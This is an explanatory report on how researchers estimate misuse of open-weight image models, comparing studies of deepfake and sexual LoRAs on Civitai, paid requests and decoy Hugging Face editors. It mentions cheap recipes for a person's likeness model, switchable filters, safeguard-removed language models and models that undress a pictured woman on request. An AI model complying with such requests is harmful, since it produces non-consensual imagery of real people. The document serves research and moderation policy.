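# Using observed real-world use to judge open model releases

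## Open weights, model hubs and the release question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the company that made it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama language models and Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people use the model through a website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), so every request goes to machines the developer controls.

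"Open model" is a looser term than "open source". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the training data and code, sets an age limit or attaches a licence that forbids certain uses.

People use open image models for advertising, animation and art, and some use them to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Once the weights are public, nobody can see most of this use. Developers still have to consider it when deciding whether to publish weights, and the websites that host models have to consider it when deciding which ones to take down. Both rely on partial public traces, such as download counts, posted images and requests to hosted tools.

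### Base models, derived models and LoRA

A base model is a model as its developer originally released it. A derived model is one that someone makes by further training (fine-tuning) or editing a base model, for example to draw in a particular style or to handle a language the original handled badly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the original.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models. A neural network stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

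$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where $r$ is a small number that whoever trains the model chooses. Training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a square matrix 12,288 on a side, with $r = 4$, it adjusts 98,304 numbers instead of about 151 million. Hu and colleagues shrank the file that stores an adaptation of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

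Image-makers adopted the method, which made it possible for hobbyists to make their own models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making a LoRA of a chosen person can take as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) stresses that a LoRA can steer a base model towards output its developer never intended, and that the file can keep circulating long after the request that prompted it.

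LoRAs complicate counts of use in two ways. A LoRA only works when added to a base model, so each one in use requires a copy of a base model, but one copy can serve hundreds of LoRAs. Users can also load several LoRAs at once, and the combination may produce something that none of them is advertised as producing.

### From developer to user

A model hub is a website where people upload and download models. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, treat uploading by outsiders as the key feature, so they exclude Midjourney, an image service whose customers can query its models but cannot easily add their own. Hugging Face, the best-known general hub, held over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, and Hawkins and colleagues (2025) put the number at more than 1.2 million. Civitai, which opened in late 2022, specialises in image generation and shows sample pictures beside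 each model. There are many smaller hubs, and Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected image models from eight sites.

Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted model that people could use but not download, and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). The open release in August 2022 came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter meant to block NSFW images. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), none of these proved a substantial barrier, because nobody can effectively enforce usage terms on a model that people run on their own computers, and users could switch the filter off.

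A hub, Hugging Face, then hosted the weights, and version 1.5 alone was still being downloaded over 3 million times a month when Hawkins and colleagues checked. An adapter-maker, often an amateur, downloads the base model, trains a LoRA on a small set of pictures and uploads it to Civitai with a name, some tags, a description and a few sample images. Finally, a user downloads the LoRA, adds it to a copy of the base model on a home computer and generates pictures. Other users don't handle either file and instead use an app or website that somebody else has built with the derived model.

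The public record gets thinner at each step from the developer to the home user. The developer publishes an announcement and perhaps a technical report, and the hub adds download counts. The adapter-maker's page describes what the file is for, though the maker may not disclose all of it. Home users leave no public record unless they post the pictures. People also modify a model, upload the result and modify it again, so a file may be several steps removed from anything the original developer released. Hubs distribute these files without seeing what they generate, and *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) points out that LoRAs can spread widely before anyone has inspected any of the images they produce.

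### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that set open models apart from closed ones, starting with broader access. A developer may want to restrict who gets the weights, but this is hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Some people still lack the expertise to use the weights or can't afford the hardware.

Open models are also more customisable. Closed developers sometimes sell fine-tuning within limits they set, but anyone who holds a model's weights can alter any part of it. A hospital can use this freedom to adapt a model to its records. People also use it to make safeguard-removed models, which are versions of language models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

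Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone else. This privacy benefits banks and clinics that handle confidential data, and every other local user has it too.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. The developer and the hubs can stop offering the model, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads.

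The last property is weak monitoring. People run open models on their own computers, on rented general-purpose servers or through companies that specialise in hosting models, and by default the developer sees none of the requests. Specialist hosts know which models they run, so they hold some of the few records of actual requests. Elsewhere there is usually no telemetry (usage records that software or a service sends back to its operator).

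The last two properties matter most for the use of evidence. Irreversibility makes use data necessary. A closed developer can release a model, watch what people do with it and correct mistakes, but an open developer can't withdraw a release and has to judge it beforehand, largely by what people did with earlier, similar models. Weak monitoring makes that data scarce, because most use of those earlier models went unobserved too. Closed models are also misused. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of an episode that began in late December 2025. Unlike an open developer, though, xAI could have tightened the controls on its model after release.

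### NSFW, deepfakes, NCII and CSAM

Much of the confusion in debates about image models comes from counting one of these categories as another.

- NSFW ("not safe for work") means sexual or otherwise adult content, which may be lawful and consensual and may depict nobody real.
- A deepfake is a realistic synthetic depiction of an identifiable real person, sexual or not, and a deepfake model is a derived model made to depict such a person.
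- NCII, non-consensual intimate imagery, means sexual images of a real person without that person's consent.
- CSAM is child sexual abuse material, for which consent is never a defence, and UK law extends it to computer-generated images that look like photographs.

The categories partly overlap. A satirical video of a politician is a deepfake but not NCII. An explicit picture of an invented adult is NSFW and none of the others. A sexual deepfake of a woman who did not consent is also NCII and NSFW.

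Researchers count different things, so their totals differ. Hawkins and colleagues labelled models separately for depicting a real person and for advertising sexual content, so a model could carry either label or both. Kamachee and colleagues measured NSFW use of video models and stated their assumption that it was an informative proxy for NCII. That proxy may be reasonable for comparing base models, but it cannot give the amount of NCII. Wang and colleagues counted as harmful anything that at least one of seven hubs prohibits or restricts. Their total therefore covers much more than abuse, since it includes sexualised poses and copyright infringement as well as sexual content involving minors.

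### Who decides, and between what

The developer makes the release decision, once for each base model, and it is rarely a plain yes or no. Solaiman sets out six levels of access:

1. fully closed
2. staged release, in which access widens over time
3. hosted access through the developer's own interface
4. access through a cloud service or API
5. downloadable weights
6. fully open, with training data and the other components published as well

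Developers make the weights public at the fifth level, and they cannot undo that step. Releasing a model in stages lets them learn about it first. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it and outside partners studied the risks. A staged release can fail if the model leaks, as Stable Diffusion did. Developers can also change what they release, for instance by filtering sexual images out of the training data.

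The hub repeatedly has to decide whether to remove models, usually derived models uploaded by strangers. For a model that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face says it may lower its visibility, ask the uploader to make it private, gate access (so that people must request it) or disable it. In an early case, from June 2022, a YouTuber uploaded a language model trained on posts from a message board notorious for hate speech. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested the model could stay up with more disclaimers and without the page's built-in demo. Staff looked for a form of gating that would restrict it to research, could not find one, and blocked the model completely.

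Hubs can also ban a whole class of models, as Civitai did in May 2025 with models made to recreate real people's likenesses. That ban followed new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Governments and payment companies can apply such pressure, but the hub still has to act. A hub can restore a model it removed by mistake, so it has more room for error than a developer. But its decisions have less reach, because copies survive elsewhere and removal may cause displacement, where misuse moves to another tool or site.

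Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a hub could consider when judging a model: the use its maker intended, the misuse that has actually happened, and the use its capabilities make likely. Intended use is the easiest to judge, because the model's title and description often reveal it. The other two require monitoring or foresight, both of which take a lot of resources. Even so, Hugging Face already considers observed use, at least on paper. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists how people have used a model as one of three things the company weighs, along with the model's origin and how its developers handle it.

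### Use distribution and misuse share

A model's use distribution is the way its total use divides among purposes, harmful and harmless. If people made a million images with a model, the distribution would give the fraction that were landscapes, product mock-ups, lawful adult images, NCII and so on. Nobody has that table for any open model that people run at home. What researchers can usually estimate is a misuse share, the fraction of some stated total that is misuse:

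$$\text{misuse share} = \frac{\text{misuse within the total}}{\text{total}}$$

Anyone reporting a misuse share has to state the total it is measured against, because the share depends on that total. Suppose a hub lists 100 derived models, 10 of which exist to make NCII, and those 10 account for half of all downloads in a month. The misuse share is 10% by models and 50% by downloads. The share of generated images could be higher or lower than either, since one person may download a model and never use it while another generates thousands of images.

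Even an accurate misuse share would not settle either decision. It doesn't measure volume, since 1% of 50 million images is 500,000, while half of 200 images is 100. It doesn't measure severity either, so a pirated cartoon character and an image of a child's abuse count the same. The developer needs to know the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds compared with no release. The share can be high even if the release adds little harm, as when the same people already had tools that worked as well. The share also doesn't measure the value of the harmless uses. For a hub, a figure for a whole site or family of models is weak evidence about the one file under review. A base model with a misuse share of 2% may have derived models that serve no purpose except abuse, and a hub can remove those without removing the base model.

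## Counting misuse in public hub records

Besides the uploader's tags and description, a model's page on Civitai shows the upload date, the number of downloads and pictures that users have made with it. Researchers can collect these records, known as metadata, for nearly every model on the site. To turn them into a misuse share, they have to make four choices:

- the unit, meaning the thing they count (models, downloads, posted images or paid requests)
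- the denominator, meaning the total they measure against, such as every model on a hub or only those with a certain number of downloads
- the label, meaning the rule for deciding that an item is NSFW or a deepfake
- the time window, which matters because hubs grow and change their rules quickly

These choices can change a figure several-fold, even for the same site in the same month. Whatever researchers choose, they still don't measure misuse directly. Hub records show NSFW content and deepfake models, and neither is the same as NCII. Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can get statistics on NCII generation from these sites.

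### NSFW models and images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected the site's records of 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images up to 15 December 2023. They took the 500 most common tags on models and the 500 most common on images, had ChatGPT sort them into themes, and corrected the results by hand. They counted a model or image as NSFW if it had a tag from the NSFW theme. By this rule, 17% of models and 72% of images were NSFW.

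Part of the gap comes from people using ordinary models to make NSFW images. Civitai separately flags some models as NSFW, and 88% of the NSFW images came from models without that flag. Users often asked for NSFW content in the prompt. A count of NSFW models therefore misses most NSFW use.

The rest of the gap may come from the labels. The NSFW theme for images included tags such as "sexy attire", which could apply to a picture of a clothed adult. Some of these tags came from users and some from Amazon's image-recognition software. The NSFW share of models also depends on the label. It is 17% of the same 87,042 models by tags, but 8.75% by Civitai's own flag. Wei and colleagues also used OpenAI's moderation tool to check the prompts that users had published with their images, and it marked 27% of the prompts as NSFW. NSFW shares from a single snapshot of one site therefore range from 9% to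 72%.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025) followed Civitai for longer in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, gathering 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models from late 2022 to the end of 2024. They used Civitai's rating of each image on a five-step scale from PG to XXX. The NSFW share of new images rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. An earlier dataset that both had worked on showed a similar rise, from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024.

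Wagner and Cetinic seem to count every rating above PG as NSFW. Civitai's next rating, PG-13, covers revealing clothing and light gore, so the share of sexually explicit images must be lower than 80%. Classifiers of this kind also wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and in a sample of about 40,000 of the images, female figures outnumbered male ones by six to one. The rise in the NSFW share is more convincing than the 80% figure, since the same biases probably affected both early and late images. The rise would be misleading only if Civitai had changed how it rated images during that period.

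### Civitai's own account

Civitai has given a much lower figure, saying that less than 20% of posted content was "PG-13" or above, according to Goldman's *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* (December 2023). The founder, Justin Maier, objected to press reports that put NSFW content at 60%. That figure was based on 50,000 images and dated from June 2023, when Civitai's own image generator was still in internal testing. Maier described most users as hobbyists who make fan fiction, anime characters, photorealistic pictures and fashion.

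The company's figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The collection by Wei and colleagues ended in the same month, and 72% of its images had NSFW tags. Wagner and Cetinic's earlier dataset showed 56% two months before. A stricter definition of NSFW can't explain the difference, because "PG-13 or above" is already very broad. Goldman gives no sample or method for the company's number, and Civitai had an interest in a low one. For posted images, the researchers' figures deserve more weight because other people can check them.

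But Civitai could see how many images users generated on its site, which the researchers could not. It told Goldman that the number was 3 million a day. At that pace, users would generate as many images in two weeks as Wagner and Cetinic found posted over two years. Posted images are therefore a small, self-selected part of what people make even on Civitai's own servers, and people also make images at home.

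### Deepfake models

Tags work even less well for deepfakes. Wei and colleagues used tags to class 23.5% of models and 33% of images as deepfakes. The deepfake theme's main tags for images were "bands" and "realistic", and neither shows that a picture depicts a real person, so the 33% figure is best ignored.

Wei and colleagues also used a better measure than tags, based on Civitai's flag for models that reproduce a real person. 13,516 models (15.5%) had this flag. They counted an image as a deepfake if its maker had used one of those models. By this measure, 5.5% of images were deepfakes, a sixth of the share measured by tags.

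About a year later, Wagner and Cetinic found the same kind of flag on 33,804 adapters (LoRAs and similar add-on files), or 15.3% of all adapters on the site. The share had barely changed, but the number of flagged models had grown two and a half times.

Hawkins and colleagues used another label, the "Celebrity" tag, which uploaders choose themselves. They found 34,439 models with this tag on Civitai, with 14,908,183 downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The total is close to Wagner and Cetinic's, although the labels differ, so about 34,000 is a reasonable estimate of the number of openly labelled deepfake models on Civitai at that time. Uploaders apply the tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had tags for Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

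### Paid requests

Civitai users can also post a "bounty", which offers a reward in the site's virtual currency for a model or picture that other users compete to provide. Bounties come closer to measuring demand than a count of models does, because requesters describe what they want and offer to pay for it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers 4,847 public bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, about 62% of which asked for a LoRA.

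Requesters usually attach example pictures. The researchers counted a request as NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its pictures R or higher, which covered 43% of requests. They then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to find remaining requests that asked for NSFW content in words, which raised the share to 48%. The weekly share had passed half by September 2024. The average payment was $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others. Recorded payments totaled only about $27,000, though some requesters seem to have paid extra privately.

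The researchers also compared Civitai's ratings with OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged 31% of the requests that had pictures, and it agreed with Civitai's ratings on 77% of them. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers treated Civitai's R level, which covers partial nudity and graphic violence, as safe. Part of the disagreement was therefore about whether R-rated content counts as unsafe.

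Of the requests, 323 (6.7%) asked for deepfakes, and 24 of those were NSFW. A person checked every candidate that GPT-4.1 proposed and removed 23 that did not target a real person, but nobody checked the requests that GPT-4.1 did not flag. GPT-4.1 also refused to process the most explicit pictures, so it judged requests with NSFW pictures by their title and description alone. It could easily have missed a deepfake request that named nobody, so 24 is more likely to be too low than too high. A requester could also ask for an innocent-looking LoRA of a real person and use it to make NCII at home.

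Here are the main shares from all four studies.

| Study | What the researchers counted on Civitai | NSFW share | Deepfake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 87,042 models, to December 2023 | 17% by tags, 8.75% by Civitai's flag | 23.5% by tags, 15.5% by Civitai's flag |
| Wei and colleagues | 2.7 million posted images, to December 2023 | 72% by tags | 33% by tags, 5.5% by the model used |
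| Wagner and Cetinic | 40.6 million posted images, 2023 to 2024 | 41% rising to 80%, by Civitai's rating | no figure |
| Wagner and Cetinic | 221,304 adapters, to January 2025 | no figure | 15.3% by Civitai's flag |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 10,191 LoRAs with at least 250 downloads, to December 2024 | 3.9%, from the model's name | 18.5%, from the name and description |
| *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* | 4,847 paid requests, October 2023 to January 2025 | 43% by pictures, 48% with text | 6.7% |

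### Share against volume

The ranking of two base models can reverse depending on whether one compares shares or totals. Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled sample shows this for Stable Diffusion and Flux, a family of image models that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

They searched Hugging Face and Civitai for text-to-image models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name. They dropped little-used models and copies of the base models, and on Civitai they kept only LoRAs. That left 15,349 derived models, which they labelled one by one. A model counted as a deepfake if its name or description pointed to a real person, either directly or through a character that the person had played. These are the results for Civitai:

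| | Flux | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models in the sample | 3,072 | 7,119 |
| Deepfake models | 1,085 | 799 |
| Deepfake share of models | 35% | 11% |
| Downloads of all models in the sample | 3,437,262 | 8,976,676 |
| Downloads of deepfake models | 721,705 | 759,049 |
| Deepfake share of downloads | 21% | 8.5% |

Deepfake models make up three times as large a share of Flux's derived models as of Stable Diffusion's, and two and a half times as large a share of downloads. But the number of deepfake downloads is nearly the same for both, and slightly higher for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's share of downloads is lower because people downloaded its other derived models far more often, which raises its total downloads without reducing the number of deepfake downloads.

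In both families, deepfakes made up a smaller share of downloads than of models. Deepfake Flux models, for example, averaged 665 downloads, while other Flux models averaged about 1,370. Sexual models on Hugging Face showed the opposite pattern, making up 3.4% of the Flux models there but 12.6% of the Flux downloads. A count of models can therefore either overstate or understate use.

A hub can use the share of models that are deepfakes to estimate how many new Flux LoRAs its moderators should expect to be deepfakes. The download total measures how many copies of deepfake models people have taken, but it depends on the time window. Flux had been out for under five months and Stable Diffusion models had been on Civitai for about two years, so Flux deepfakes were gaining downloads roughly five times as fast.

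The totals also apply only to this sample. The deepfake models in it had about 1.5 million downloads on Civitai, a tenth of the 14.9 million for models with the "Celebrity" tag. Many uploaders evidently don't put the base model in the name. If makers of Stable Diffusion LoRAs leave it out more often than makers of Flux LoRAs, the real total for Stable Diffusion could be far higher than the total for Flux.

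### The jump in August 2024

Hawkins and colleagues also counted new "Celebrity" models on Civitai month by month. The number jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. They suggest that Flux may have caused the rise, because it made better pictures than earlier open models and people could adapt it cheaply. Their other data fit this explanation, since deepfakes made up a growing share of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai from August onwards, and 44.3% of those from December.

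The timing alone doesn't prove it. The monthly count combines models for every base model, so it doesn't show how much of the jump consisted of Flux LoRAs. Civitai was also growing quickly throughout 2024. And because an adapter needs a compatible base model, some uploaders may have remade their old Stable Diffusion deepfake adapters for Flux, which would raise the count even if they depicted the same people. To find out, researchers would have to sort the uploads from before and after August by base model and by the person depicted.

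### Who uploads and who asks

A small number of accounts produced most of the deepfake models. The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 uploaders, an average of 12 each. About half of the uploaders (1,397) had uploaded only one model, so the rest accounted for 96% of the total. One account had uploaded 975.

Model counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people want deepfakes. If the most active uploader had never joined, the total would be almost 3% lower, but demand might be the same. The concentration helps a hub's moderators, who can check a prolific account's other uploads once they have found one bad model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users.

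Downloads are concentrated too. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 0.3% of the total, received almost 10% of the downloads. Requests are spread more widely than uploads. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, the most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake requests, compared with 49% of the NSFW requests. That difference is modest and, with only 323 deepfake requests, may not mean much.

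### Errors in the labels

Most labels come from uploaders, who may be careless or have something to hide. When Hawkins and colleagues collected their data, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models of them. An uploader could keep a deepfake model on the site by choosing innocent example pictures, and had good reason to avoid explicit tags. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" but only 0.1% had "nsfw". Some uploaders were more open in the description, including one who wrote that the training pictures were NSFW and that the model's output tended to be NSFW too.

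The low number of models with both labels is therefore weak evidence that few people wanted NCII. In the hand-labelled sample, only 127 Stable Diffusion models and 130 Flux models counted as both deepfake and sexual, most of them because the person depicted worked in adult entertainment. Gorwa and Veale also note that uploaders can train a model in ways that disguise its purpose, which could fool moderators even at a hub with more of them than Civitai, and that users can combine a celebrity model with a pornographic one when neither model's page has to mention NCII.

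A hub's own flags also miss cases. Civitai puts a notice on some requests for real people, stating that only work-safe pictures are allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the deepfake requests that were otherwise safe for work, but on only 58% of the NSFW ones. Using the notice to find deepfake requests would therefore miss a larger share of the NSFW requests, which matter most.

Searching by keyword can produce the opposite error, counting models that have nothing to do with abuse. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms they associated with NCII and CSAM, and found over 29,000 models. Some of the terms were ordinary words such as "realistic", and they warn that a term alone doesn't confirm what a model is for. These models are therefore candidates for review, and a much smaller number of them could be abusive.

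Wang and colleagues did more to filter their results. They searched eight hubs for 99 keywords drawn from the hubs' own rules, then used GPT-5 to review the page of each image model the search found. Of 28,948 image models, 23,947 had pages advertising at least one use that some hub bans or restricts. That is 83% of the image models found by searching for suspicious words, so it doesn't show the share among all models on those hubs.

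Wang and colleagues' data run to May 2026, but only 935 of the models they found were deepfakes, compared with Hawkins and colleagues' 34,439 at the end of 2024. Civitai's 2025 ban on such models and the search method probably each explain some of the difference. A search for words taken from hub rules would miss a LoRA whose page has little on it except an actress's name. Wang and colleagues also found 66 models whose names disguised a sensitive word with symbols or odd spellings, and they treat their total as a lower bound.

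Wang and colleagues tested how well labels describe what a model can do. Two experts read the pages of 500 models, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs with 90% accuracy, so GPT-5 was good at reading what uploaders had written. The researchers then generated images with 170 of the labelled models and 18 base models, and had another AI model score how harmful the images were from 1 to 5. The labelled models averaged 3.42 for the kinds of harm they advertised, and the base models averaged 3.07. Models with harmful labels were better at producing harmful images, but the base models scored only slightly lower, so a model without a harmful label isn't necessarily harmless.

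Wagner and Cetinic examined the captions of training pictures, which training software often stores inside the finished model file. Uploaders are less likely to tidy up these captions. Among the most downloaded models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual caption tag, and about 5.6% had keywords that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Software wrote most of the captions, using the vocabulary of an anime image site. Those captions show what the software detected in the pictures, which may differ from what the model's maker wanted. Many files have no captions.

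### What a download measures

Download counts don't record what people did with a model after downloading it. Wei and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's downloads and the number of images people posted with it. The correlation was 0.34 for deepfake models and 0.29 for NSFW models, so downloads explained roughly a tenth of the variation in posted images.

Their averages also make it possible to work out how the shares change from one unit to the next. Models with Civitai's NSFW flag had 3,843 downloads on average, and the others had 1,156. Since 8.75% of models had the flag, their share of downloads was

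$$\frac{0.0875 \times 3843}{0.0875 \times 3843 + 0.9125 \times 1156} \approx 24\%$$

NSFW models' share of downloads was nearly three times their share of models, but people had used them for only 9.5% of posted images. Deepfake models accounted for 15.5% of models, 6.5% of downloads and 5.5% of posted images.

Posted images are the closest of the three measures to actual use, but Civitai's rules kept sexual pictures of real people off the site, so people who made them had to keep them private or post them elsewhere. The low share of NCII among posted images therefore partly reflects those rules.

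Download cut-offs also distort the shares. Hawkins and colleagues left out models with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, which made it practical to label the rest by hand. Deepfake models tend to have fewer downloads than others, so the cut-off probably removed a larger proportion of them and lowered their share. It would also remove most models of private individuals, such as a classmate or a former partner, because few strangers would want one. Ten downloads of such a model could seriously harm that person. Newer models are also more likely to be excluded, since they have had less time to reach the threshold.

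The two hubs also count downloads over different periods, Civitai over a model's lifetime and Hugging Face over a single month. In the sample, Flux deepfake models had 721,705 downloads on Civitai and 75,632 on Hugging Face, a ratio of almost ten to one. Flux had been out for nearly five months, so Civitai's figure averages roughly 145,000 a month, about twice Hugging Face's. This correction is rough because uploaders added the models at different times and downloads don't arrive evenly.

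Copies also inflate totals taken across several hubs. Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate model. About 41% of the models in their total were copies that one hub had taken from another. Hawkins and colleagues also kept possible duplicates, because they wanted to measure each hub separately. Counting copies makes sense for measuring how available a model is, since each copy is another place to get it, but it overstates how many different models people have made.

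## Observing what users actually ask for

Hub records show what people upload, download and choose to post. To find out what people want from a model, researchers need their requests, meaning the text they type and, for an image editor, the accompanying picture. An outsider can see a request only if the user sends it to another machine or person. Someone who runs a model on a home computer does neither, so no source directly records this local use.

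| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy tools set up by researchers | Requests from people who take the decoy for a working tool | People who use other tools |
| Logs of hosted services | Requests, or at least their topics | People who run the model themselves |
| Scans of exposed servers | Which models are installed on machines that anyone can reach | The requests, and every properly secured machine |
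| Forum posts | Requests that people make to each other | People who make images alone |
| Interviews and surveys | Private use and its effects, as people describe them | People who refuse to answer, lie or don't know |

### Decoy image editors on Hugging Face

Besides storing models, Hugging Face lets people publish "Spaces", small web apps that run a model for anyone with a browser. The site had 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, but researchers had no dataset of what users typed into them. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how the European nonprofit AI Forensics collected such a dataset.

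The researchers published image-editing Spaces of their own. Visitors could upload a picture and describe a change to it, as in any other editor, but the Space saved the input and returned a generic error message instead of an image. The researchers did not present the Spaces as sexual tools, and they posted a notice telling visitors not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to. The Spaces did not record accounts, IP addresses or device details.

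In one week they received 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, not counting duplicates. To limit how much of this material people had to look at, the researchers classified the submissions with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that reads text and images, then checked some of its labels by hand. Bouchaud and Semenzin give the results as percentages of several totals, so the counts below are approximate.

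| Type of request | Percentage as published | Number | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of submissions | 789 | 73% |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 | 58% |
| Targeting an apparent minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Depicting a recognisable person | 3.6% of submissions | 39 | 3.6% |

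The other 292 submissions were ordinary editing jobs, such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

The 655 requests are the closest count of attempted NCII in the evidence so far, but some may not be NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it is unclear how many of the people pictured were real and how many were AI-generated. A few users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or a consenting partner. The researchers think it highly likely that users believed the tool worked and were trying to make such images of real people.

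Almost all the requests to the decoys concerned people who were not famous, whereas the deepfake models that researchers counted on Civitai mostly depicted celebrities. Someone using an image editor needs only a single photograph of a classmate or colleague and doesn't have to train or upload a model, so this kind of misuse does not appear in a hub's list of models.

### The Spaces that were already there

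The researchers also examined Spaces that other people had built. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 from each, and used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of those that output images or video. Of these nearly 500 Spaces, the model classified about 15 (3%) as checking their output for explicit content and none as checking the user's text or picture. Most of the 15 used the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, which returns an error in place of any picture it classifies as explicit.

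This audit covers only each Space's own code. A Space may also send its requests to an outside company that has its own filters, or use a model that handles such requests badly, so the researchers tested the models too. They took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman, and asked in six plain words for her to be topless. Seven complied. The researchers did not try to get around any safeguards.

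The test was small, with one picture and one request sent to each of nine models. It shows that someone looking for an undressing tool could find one near the top of the list, but it doesn't measure what proportion of all the site's image editors would comply. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that Hugging Face did not develop all the tools in the test. Still, if working Spaces receive requests like those sent to the decoys, they probably fulfil many of them.

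### Mistakes in the press

Several news reports applied the percentages to the wrong totals. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* states that 83% of "the requests" sought to undress the person in the picture. That would be 897 of the 1,081 submissions, but the correct figure is 655.

All 1,081 requests the researchers saw went to their own decoys, which were new and had no established users. MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026) mistakenly places these requests in the "biggest" Spaces on the site.

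Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes the test of nine tools and then writes that only 3% of "the tools it audited" had moderation. That figure comes from the separate audit of nearly 500 Spaces. It can't refer to the nine tools, as a reader would naturally assume, because 3% of nine is less than one tool.

The nonprofit's web page may have contributed to the confusion. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) lists the 6.7% directly after the figures for undressing requests and for women, without stating what it is a percentage of. It could mean 44, 53 or 72 requests, depending on which total the reader assumes. The full study makes clear that it is a share of the sexual requests, which gives 53.

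### What the 73% applies to

If the 1,081 submissions were independent draws from some larger pool of requests, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{1081}} \approx 0.026$$

or about 2.6 percentage points either way. That is small enough to ignore, but the submissions were probably not independent. One person can send many, and because the decoys recorded no accounts, nobody can tell how many people were involved. If each visitor sent five requests, all sexual or all innocent, the sample would in effect consist of about 216 people and the margin would grow to 5.9 points.

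The 73% is also a share of submissions, and repeat attempts could make the share of users quite different, either higher or lower. Everyone who tried a decoy got an error, and some would have reworded the request and tried again, which removing duplicates would not catch. If people with sexual requests tried four times on average and everyone else tried once, the 789 sexual submissions would have come from about 197 people and the 292 others from 292 people, so only 40% of visitors would have wanted something sexual. The real numbers are unknown, and people who wanted a background removed may have been just as persistent.

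The kind of tool matters more than either of these problems. Stan notes that mainstream products such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests to undress people. People who have been refused have a strong reason to look for an unknown Space on Hugging Face, while people with innocent requests have little reason to, since they can use those products or the editor on their phone. Free, unmoderated editors therefore receive a much larger proportion of sexual requests than image editors in general, even if few people overall want such pictures.

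Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that 73% is a lower bound on the explicit content that such Spaces process, because they did not market the decoys as sexual. This is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise themselves as sexual, but less convincing for ordinary ones. A well-known editor with regular users might receive more innocent requests than a new one, and a working editor would not prompt people to retry after an error. The researchers also don't say how many decoys they ran or how the results varied between them, so one decoy with unusual visitors could have affected the total.

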